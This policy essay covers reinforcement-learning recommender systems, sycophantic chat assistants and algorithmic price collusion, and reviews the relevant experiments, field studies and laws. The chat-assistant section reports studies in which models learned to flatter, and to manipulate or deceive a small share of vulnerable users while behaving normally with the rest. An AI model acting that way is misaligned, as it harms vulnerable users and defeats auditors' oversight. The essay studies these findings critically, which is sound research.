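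Supporters of existing law have a partial answer. One body would look for gaps, and each regulator could demand data from the companies it oversees. The British government took this approach in a 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators but proposed central staff to monitor risks that cross their boundaries. This would be cheaper than a new licensing system and would still cover the company with the spreadsheet. However, the central staff would need some authority. If they discovered the suburb's problem and could only write to the transport agency, the residents would depend on that agency's willingness to act.

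## Do systems rewarded for engagement change the people who use them?

If feeds only show people what they already like, there is little reason to restrict the reward. Disclosure would help users choose a feed that suits them, and existing law could deal with firms that lie. But if a feed creates the tastes it satisfies, the reward itself is the problem, and a notice or an off switch offers much less protection. The answer also affects liability, because a firm did not cause a teenager's depression if its feed only responded to the mood she was already in.

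There is good evidence that feeds ranked by engagement change what people see, and some evidence that they change feelings and opinions, mostly by small amounts and mostly about politics. The claim that RL does this more than other ranking methods is based almost entirely on simulations.

### How changing a user can raise reward

Records of clicks don't include the reasons for them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicks because his friends appear in the photos. The system's state is the same for both, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

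Something outside the state therefore affects the next click. If recommendations can change it, and users click more as a result, the system can earn more reward by changing people. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define a system as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

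They tested the idea on simulated users. The system shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The simulation is also built so that each post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

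Suppose each right-wing post shown to the strong left user raises the chance of a click on a left-wing post by five percentage points. If the system shows only left-wing posts, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it starts with seven right-wing posts, those bring in only 0.7 expected clicks, but they raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post from 40% to 75%. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then bring in 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 expected clicks, for a total of about 18.

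The system learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing mainly right-wing posts, and the second half showing mainly left-wing posts. With right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of posts. It didn't try to change the centrist's preferences, because the simulation gave it no way to do so. It also used the three stages on users not included in training, so it had learned a general method rather than memorising the five training users.

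The result depends heavily on the simulation's rule that opposing views polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on earlier research, but field experiments that showed people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. Tampering also brought little extra reward in the simulation. A simple alternative that picked sources at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. The system still settled on tampering each time the researchers retrained it, which suggests that even a small advantage can be enough for a system to learn to tamper.

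### Comparing RL with a short-sighted system

That simulation didn't test whether a system that ignores the future would also change its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this, again with simulated people, by comparing a system that maximised immediate engagement with one that used RL to maximise engagement over time.

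In their model, a user's taste is a direction, and an item scores well if it points the same way. If a user's taste turns by a right angle, an item that matches the new taste perfectly scores 1 by that taste and 0 by the old one. The researchers could therefore judge the items each user chose by the user's taste at the time, by their initial taste, and by the taste they would have developed under random recommendations.

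| Taste used to judge the items | Short-sighted system | RL | RL with a penalty for changing tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Taste after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The RL system produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. But the users' eventual choices had about zero value when judged by their original tastes. A firm that measured only engagement would have considered this a success.

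The short-sighted system also changed people, though less, so a law that limited the horizon would reduce the problem in this model without removing it. The penalty worked much better, but it reduced engagement to 30% below what RL had achieved, a loss that a firm would be unlikely to accept voluntarily.

The simulated people partly adjust their tastes to suit what they expect to be offered, an idea Carroll and colleagues took from economics. People with certain tastes also choose more predictably, so the system benefits from moving users towards those tastes. The researchers deliberately picked a setting in which RL would act on this incentive, and they say not every real setting will have it.

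Their comparison with random recommendations addresses a problem any regulator would face, because people's tastes change anyway. Someone who discovers jazz through a music app hasn't necessarily been manipulated, and a system that kept everyone's taste fixed would be a bad one. Random recommendations show roughly how people would have changed without a system steering them. But people don't normally watch videos at random, so a regulator would still have to decide which changes are harmful.

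### Feeds change what people see

The best evidence from real platforms is about Twitter, now called X. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. The researchers then asked the users about every tweet in random order.

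The tweets picked by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the average tweet it picked would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Its picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users liked its selection very slightly better overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (−0.18).

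The last result suggests that engagement doesn't always reflect what people prefer. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, but they apparently spent some of that time on political tweets they would rather not have seen.

What people say they want is also an imperfect guide. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's 20 or so tweets by stated preference, most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about the same. Favoring the less hostile of equally popular tweets avoided much of this problem. A platform choosing from millions of tweets, rather than 20 or so, might find polite posts from the other side that users would welcome.

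More recent evidence suggests that X's feed still works this way. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39.2% more toxic content and 32.3% more polarising content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The algorithm also amplified right-leaning content for left-leaning users by more than 22%, so it was not simply reflecting its users' politics.

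The reward for engagement may not be responsible for the political tilt. X's owner, Elon Musk, may have his own preferences, and the platform can change its algorithm without telling anyone. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, so his views can't be the whole explanation. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to know the reward and any rules that override it.

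The results also vary between platforms. On Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed was more political than the ranked feed. The results show that ranking changes what people see, but not that engagement ranking always makes a feed more political.

### Effects on feelings and opinions

People who are shown angrier posts may not become angrier themselves. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model picked out political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

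The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed it. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants had these posts pushed far down the page, some had extra ones added, and the rest kept their normal feeds for comparison. Everyone rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error were wide, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees. The researchers note that hostility between American parties has risen by about as much over three years. However, they measured the effects the day after the experiment, and the effects may have faded soon afterwards.

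Emotions changed only briefly. In surveys shown in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in either. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

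This is good evidence that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. It is weaker evidence against rewarding engagement, because the researchers chose which posts to move. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts didn't attract more than moderate ones. Removing the hostile posts didn't significantly reduce the time people spent on X. If a longer study confirmed that, a regulator could ask for their removal without much loss to the platform.

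In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm as X ran it. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people finished the study. About a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

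Turning on the algorithmic feed moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the median to the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

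Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported, how they felt about the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives.

The likely explanation is that people who turned the algorithm on began following new accounts, especially those of conservative activists. By the end, these users' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Those who turned the algorithm off still followed the accounts they had found while it was on, so it still influenced feeds that looked like their own choices.

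After early warnings about rabbit holes on YouTube, several studies found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. This suggests that they were looking for those channels, which supports the view that feeds mostly reveal tastes. But a subscription is weak evidence of a taste the feed didn't shape if an earlier recommendation led to it, so researchers would need to know how the user first found the channel.

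### Why the Facebook and Instagram studies found so little

The largest experiments suggest otherwise. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found no significant change in the political attitudes or knowledge of Facebook and Instagram users who were given chronological feeds.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept Facebook's algorithm but made it show people less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Among 23,377 users, such sources supplied 36.2% of the content the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the comparison group. After up to three months, the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. Treated users also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which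 suggests that their tastes stayed the same while their feeds changed.

Both studies removed something that people had already been exposed to, often for years. If an algorithm influences people mainly early on, by introducing them to accounts and ideas, removing it later may have little effect. Gauthier and colleagues found this pattern on X, where turning the algorithm on changed people's opinions but turning it off didn't. However, the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and perhaps they were easier to influence. An experiment on people who had just joined a platform would avoid this problem.

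Political posts also made up only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw in 2020, compared with about half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected. Changing a small part of someone's feed should have a smaller effect. Piccardi and colleagues also targeted hostile posts directly, whereas the Facebook study reduced all posts from like-minded sources, including holiday photos.

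The Facebook and X results conflict less than they appear to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects on Facebook of 0.12 standard deviations or more, the size of the effect on X, but not slightly smaller ones. They also measured different outcomes, such as feelings towards the other party, which X's algorithm didn't change either.

None of these experiments can measure an algorithm's effect on a whole society. If a feed rewards outrage, politicians and publishers produce more of it, and people with chronological feeds see it too. Because this kind of exo-feedback reaches both groups in an experiment, it largely cancels out when they are compared, and the true effect could be larger than any of these studies found.

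The participants were adults and the main outcomes were political, so the studies also can't show whether TikTok's rabbit holes make teenagers depressed, or whether the Los Angeles jury was right about Kaley.

### Chat assistants that learn from approval

A chat assistant gets a more direct signal than a feed does, because users can rate its answers. But people may rate an answer highly because it flatters them. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, its early assessment was that users' ratings had helped make the model sycophantic.

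Flattery differs from the tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe. Their system had to give up clicks early on to create a user who would click more later. Flattery is rewarded immediately, so an assistant can learn it even if it optimizes for only one answer at a time. Limiting how far ahead the assistant plans would not prevent flattery.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models with RL on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

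Training can teach a model to manipulate vulnerable users even if they make up only 2% of all users. Suppose vulnerable users rate an honest answer 6 out of 10 and a manipulative one 9, while other users rate the same answers 7 and 2. A model that is honest with everyone gets an average rating of 0.02 × 6 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.98. Manipulating everyone lowers the average to 2.14, but manipulating only the vulnerable users raises it to 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04. Training will favour the last option, and a firm that watches the average will see only a slight improvement.

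An auditor who tests the model with ordinary conversations may also miss the problem, because it behaves well in 98% of them. The test would have to include users who seem vulnerable, such as one who is trying to give up drugs and asks whether a small dose would hurt. Williams and colleagues found that filtering the training data with another model, or adding safety training, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

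The users in that experiment were language models, so it shows what an assistant can learn, not how real people would respond. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 real people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

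These findings describe most of a harmful loop in which people reward flattery, training on their ratings can produce more of it, and flattery affects how they treat others. But no public study has followed the same people and the same assistant through several rounds of training, so it is not known whether users come to want more flattery over time or get what they wanted from the start. The withdrawn GPT-4o update doesn't settle the question, because it was available for only a few days and OpenAI's account covered the model's behaviour, not lasting changes in its users.

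### Does RL change people more than other ranking methods?

The field experiments can't show whether RL affects users differently from other methods, because none compared RL with another way of pursuing the same reward. Milli and colleagues describe Twitter's 2023 algorithm as predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. If that description is complete, the algorithm's effects on what people saw came from an ordinary prediction system. The experiments therefore support limits on engagement rewards in general more than special rules for RL.

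It is also unclear how many feeds use RL. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (*Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, 2026) say that RL methods for recommendation "remain largely experimental and are not yet widely deployed", but Kasirzadeh and Evans say that major platforms have begun to use them. Both could be right, since the documented uses at YouTube and Facebook cover single components, and platforms may still do most of their ranking with ordinary predictions.

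In theory RL should be worse, since only a system with a long horizon has an incentive to change people. But how much worse depends on how easily real people change and how well the system can detect those changes in noisy data. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that scarce data and delayed feedback make long-term outcomes difficult to optimise. A real RL system might fail to find the strategies that work well on simulated users.

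A platform could answer the question with a randomised experiment. It would assign adult volunteers to one of three systems just after they opened accounts, so that no earlier feed had shaped their tastes. All three systems would choose from the same videos and get the same reward, minutes watched. One would use a discount factor of 0 and another 0.99. The third would be a prediction model that engineers retrained every night, to test whether ordinary retraining has the same effect as RL.

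Each system would have to learn only from its own users, because otherwise the short-horizon system might copy habits that the long-horizon one had created. The platform would also need to train several copies of each system separately, because two copies of the same system can learn different things by chance. With only one copy of each, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the horizon or from chance.

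To test whether the system changes people, the researchers could show all the participants the same random selection of videos at the start, after three months and after six, and record what they chose and what they said they wanted to see. They could also measure mood and sleep. Minutes watched would be a poor measure, because a system can increase them by finding better videos without changing anyone. At the end, everyone would spend a month on the same neutral feed, which would show whether any differences lasted.

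Researchers testing whether a feed changes its users would have to keep surveying people who stopped using the app, because a feed that drives away users who prefer short visits will be left with heavy users even if it changes nobody. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, which treats attracting easier users and changing existing ones as two ways for a system to shift its audience in its own favour. A regulator might object to both, but only the second changes the people who stay.

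The number of volunteers needn't be an obstacle. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance threshold, requires about 15.7/d² people per group. For a difference of 0.05, less than half the effect on opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found, that is about 6,300 per group. The real number would be higher, because people who share a copy of the system are not independent of each other and each copy needs enough data to learn from, but the experiment would still be small for a platform with 45 million users in Europe.

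If the long-horizon system changed people's tastes much more than the other two, that would justify special scrutiny of RL, and perhaps a limit on how far ahead a feed may plan. If all three changed people equally, regulators should focus on the reward rather than on RL. If none of them changed people much over six months, the case for banning engagement rewards would be considerably weaker, at least for adults.

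## Do pricing systems learn to keep prices high without an agreement?

A pricing system can learn from its rivals as well as its customers. If the systems at two petrol stations both learn that price cuts are unprofitable, drivers may pay almost as much as they would under a cartel, even though nobody at either station has contacted the other. In simulations, pricing systems learn to keep prices high quite reliably. Evidence from real markets is more limited. Most of the new laws deal with a different problem, in which competitors share software and data.

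### The gap in the law

Competition law mainly punishes agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. A firm that watches a rival's prices and decides not to undercut them is usually within the law, even if the rival does the same and customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion.

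*Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that American court cases over pricing algorithms have so far involved an alleged agreement. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry them out. Two systems that raise prices by trial and error leave no evidence of an agreement, because there was none. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that authorities look for communication because it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price. Existing law is therefore hard to apply to systems that learn independently.

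### How Q-learning works

Most experiments on this question use Q-learning, a simple form of RL. The system keeps a table with an entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and price a. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing well afterwards. After each period, the system observes its profit r and the new state s′, and updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

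The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest evidence, with the learning rate α as the weight on the latest evidence. That evidence is the profit just earned plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the best price in the new state. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the profit is 8 and the best price in the new state also has an estimated value of 100. With α = 0.15 and γ = 0.95, the latest evidence is 8 + 0.95 × 100 = 103, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 103 = 100.45.

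The system usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. If its rival is also learning, the best price keeps changing. This is one reason Reward Reports include a question for designers about training multiple agents together. There is no mathematical guarantee that two such systems will reach stable pricing strategies.

### The experiment that raised the alarm

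*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied two Q-learning systems in a simulated market. The systems sold similar products that each cost 1 to make, and each system chose among 15 prices. If they competed only once, each would charge about 1.47, because at that price neither could gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93 for each.

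The systems remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which gave them 15 × 15 = 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries. They chose prices at random at first and gradually explored less. Nobody instructed them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used a profit-gain index:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

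An index of 0 means the firms earn the competitive profit, and 1 means they earn the monopoly profit. If the competitive profit is 20, the monopoly profit is 30 and the observed profit is 28, the index is (28 − 20)/(30 − 20) = 0.8. The firms have earned 80% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring.

Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, the average index was between 0.7 and 0.9. Both systems often charged about 1.78, 21% above the competitive price. The index fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. In laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion has often been rare with three sellers and almost absent with four or more.

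Calvano and colleagues then tested whether the systems punished price cuts, which is how economists distinguish collusion from prices that are merely high. They forced one system to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. The other system cut its own price by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Both prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the system that made the first cut lost money overall.

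The systems also priced almost competitively when they had no memory and so could not respond to a price cut. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which made future punishment matter much less, the index fell to 0.16. These results suggested that the systems had learned something like a cartel's strategy.

### Would it happen outside a simulation?

At typical settings, the systems took about 850,000 periods of training to settle, which would be 97 years if prices changed every hour. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusive outcomes only over timescales too long to matter to a firm.

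Profits in the simulation began to rise long before the systems settled, and newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used an RL method that learns about nearby prices from each observation instead of updating one entry at a time. The method could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing. In 36% of simulations, punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable. If prices changed every five minutes, 50,000 periods would take less than six months, but a period has to be long enough for customers to notice the new price and respond.

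A firm could instead train its system in a simulation before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained systems with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance may shorten the process considerably, but the systems still have to learn to coordinate in the real market.

Critics also object that the competitors in these simulations all use the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell only to 76% when one firm's costs were half the other's. When a third firm entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60% and the punishments became mild. But every firm in these tests used Q-learning, and the researchers accepted that a mixture of algorithms might make coordination harder. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*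 (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in commercial pricing.

The amount of exploration matters too. The same paper cites work in which Q-learning systems that kept exploring enough showed no collusion. That is some reassurance, but trying random prices costs money, so a firm has a reason to explore less once its profits look good.

### Is punishment really keeping prices high?

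*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of systems and found similarly high prices. In 92% of pairs, a system that cut its price for one period and then returned to its old rule lost money. But the paper also calculated the best possible plan for each system, given exactly how its partner would react. That plan, which kept adjusting to the partner's reactions, would have earned 17.5% more on average.

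If the threat of punishment were keeping prices high, such a plan should not have been profitable. The systems did not find it because they had almost stopped exploring. Calvano and colleagues had found very little room for improvement, apparently because they checked only one change at a time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs of systems until they met the original experiment's test for stability, and the best plan still gained 10.4%.

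The apparent punishment also followed price increases, which a cartel member would have little reason to punish. When the researchers forced one system to raise its price to the monopoly level, its partner cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In about nine out of ten pairs, the two systems' pricing rules led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so prices in those pairs would have recovered after any cut.

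Calvano and colleagues argued against this kind of explanation because, after a small forced price cut, both systems cut their prices further before raising them again, which looks more like punishment than a mechanical return. The newer study is more persuasive on whether the threat works, because it covers every plan a system could follow against its partner. But both sets of results come from a very simple market, and systems based on neural networks might learn more deliberate strategies.

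This explanation for high prices matters little to customers, but it makes a price drop followed by a recovery weak evidence of a threat in court. It also affects the remedy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the systems from learning and gave them new partners, prices fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on an index where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. An authority might therefore break up the coordination by making one firm replace its system, but the new pair could learn to charge high prices again.

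### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too.

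Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, put the average increase in margins at about 15%. In areas with two or three stations that had all adopted the software, margins were up by almost 40% compared with areas where none had. Frick describes this larger increase as almost a third. A margin is the gap between a station's price and its costs, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage. If the margin started at 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add about 3 cents.

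The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from prices. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, mostly in mid-2017, when suppliers said the software was becoming widely available.

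The timing makes the method plausible, but the method can still misclassify stations. A new manager who checked competitors' prices every hour might produce the same pattern without any software. Reaction speed is also one of the signs used to identify adopters, so their faster reactions to price cuts are unsurprising. The more interesting result is that they became quicker to match cuts but not increases. A station that expects its rival to match a cut immediately has little reason to lower its price.

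Stations might also have adopted the software because they expected margins to rise anyway. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters helped pay for the software. This works only if headquarters did not change anything else that affected margins at the same time.

Even if the software did raise margins, the study can't show that it learned to do so. Clark and Ershov expect many commercial products to use RL, but suppliers disclose little about how the products work. Two neighbouring stations may also have bought the same product, which could coordinate their prices in a way two separate systems could not. The researchers want competition authorities to find out which stations use which software.

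### Traders and language models

The objection about slow learning is weaker in financial markets, where systems can trade millions of times within days. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated RL traders with private information about an asset. When they compete hard, their trades quickly move the price and use up the profit. If they all hold back, they can profit from their information for longer, while everyone else trades at less accurate prices.

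The simulated traders learned to hold back from aggressive trading without communicating. Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. If there is little random trading and many investors ignore information, the traders hold back until a suspicious price movement triggers them to trade aggressively. Under other conditions, the cause is biased learning. A trader abandons an aggressive strategy after some bad luck and does not try it often enough to learn that it was good.

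Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, complains that the study uses variants of the word "collusion" 322 times while denying that there was any agreement. Collusion does ordinarily mean an agreement, and a prosecutor who had to prove one would have the same problem. But the traders earned excess profits whatever their behavior is called. A more serious limitation is that the markets were simulated, so the study does not show that real trading systems behave this way.

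Pricing agents built on language models may not need the long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Seemingly harmless phrases in their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went, so a seller could raise prices without intending to. The study traced part of this effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

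*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) considers two sellers that use the same pre-trained model. If the model leans towards high prices, both sellers inherit that tendency, even if they never exchange data. This is somewhat like sharing pricing software, except that the sellers may not know they are using the same model.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) questions how far such results apply to real markets, where firms use different models and instructions, update them at different times and have different information. Researchers have begun to study these mixed markets, for example in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Language model agents can also respond to a rival's prices without changing their underlying decision rule, so a law limited to continually learning systems might not cover them.

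### Shared software and rivals' data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), competing landlords agreed to share private information, such as signed leases and expected occupancy, and to use software that aligned their prices. Because the department alleged an agreement, it did not need a new theory of machine learning.

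Under a settlement RealPage reached in November 2025, its software generally cannot use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It also can't stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike. A monitor will check compliance for three years. Reed Smith notes that the settlement lasts seven years but could end after four.

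The court approved the deal in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. A final judgment against LivCor, one of the landlords, had followed by 1 July, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

One critic quoted by Common Dreams called the settlement a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords they could carry on mostly as usual. The settlement removes a direct channel between competitors, but it would not affect the systems in the Calvano experiment, because those systems used only their own profits and their rival's latest price, which was public.

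California's law, Assembly Bill 325, has applied since January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, including public data, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting its recommendations. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. But the law probably doesn't cover two firms that each build their own system, because they don't have a common algorithm.

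New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes but goes further. It covers software that collects information such as rents or occupancy from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly following the software's recommendations, so the state doesn't have to prove a separate agreement. It is less clear whether the law covers a landlord's own system that reads competitors' advertised rents.

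| Law or settlement | Shared software using rivals' private data | Shared software using public data | Separate systems that learn independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Yes, with an agreement | Yes, with an agreement | No |
| RealPage settlement | Yes, for RealPage's products | Mostly no | No |
| California's law | Yes, with an agreement or coercion | Yes, with an agreement or coercion | No |
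| New York's law | Yes, for rented homes | Yes, for rented homes | Probably not |

A bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024 also focused on rivals' private data. According to the summary quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), the bill includes a tool for auditing pricing algorithms. The paper suggests adding a penalty to the Q-learning update to discourage high prices. However, the right penalty would depend on the market, so a regulator could not set the same penalty for every firm.

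### Testing a seller's own data

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a suspected firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of the firm's industry. Clark and Ershov would also let regulators do this before a firm uses the system. But coordination can depend on which systems are paired. A system that keeps prices high with its usual rival might price almost competitively against an unfamiliar simulated one, as most of the frozen systems did when they were paired with new rivals. An authority would therefore have to test the actual competitors' systems together.

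In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline and colleagues propose auditing the prices a seller charged by measuring its calibrated regret. For each price, the auditor takes all the periods when the seller charged it and finds the single alternative price that would have earned the most in those periods, with rivals' prices unchanged. Calibrated regret is the average profit the seller missed by not making these substitutions.

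In the Calvano market, each firm earns about 0.323 per period when both charge 1.78. Either could earn about 0.355 by charging 1.60 while the other stayed at 1.78, so each firm's regret is 0.032. At the competitive price, regret is zero because neither firm could earn more by changing its price alone.

Suppose the law sets the limit on regret at 0.01. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most 0.01 would very likely pass. A seller whose estimated regret is at least 0.02 would very likely fail. The firms charging 1.78 would fail, while a seller with a regret of 0.015 could pass or fail.

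The calculation ignores how the rival would respond later, so a seller could not justify a high price by saying that cutting it would start a price war. The auditor also doesn't need to decide whether the systems punish each other or just stopped exploring too soon. The test can therefore detect high prices that result from independent learning, which the laws on shared software don't cover.

But an auditor needs to know what would have happened at other prices. If a seller has always charged 1.78, its records show little about how many customers it would have attracted at 1.60. The original test required sellers to try every available price at least occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement by calculating the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller can leave some prices untested, but the missing information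 counts against it. Some sellers would have to experiment more to pass, and some of their customers would pay the experimental prices.

Hartline and colleagues also explain why the test compares alternatives separately for each price the seller charged. A weaker test would check only whether one fixed price would have done better over the whole period. An algorithm could pass that weaker test even if a rival had manipulated it into charging high prices.

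They interpret their test as a "per se" rule, under which a seller that failed would break the law regardless of its intentions or whether it had an agreement. That would close the legal gap, but it could punish incompetence. A new shop that overestimates demand may charge too much for months, and its regret would be high even if its competitors played no part in the mistake. A hotel that keeps its last rooms for late bookings could also appear to be missing profit if the auditor looked too narrowly at each night's sales. An authority could instead treat a failed test as grounds for an investigation, and order a seller to change its system only if it could not explain the result.

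## Can a system's effects be known before it is deployed?

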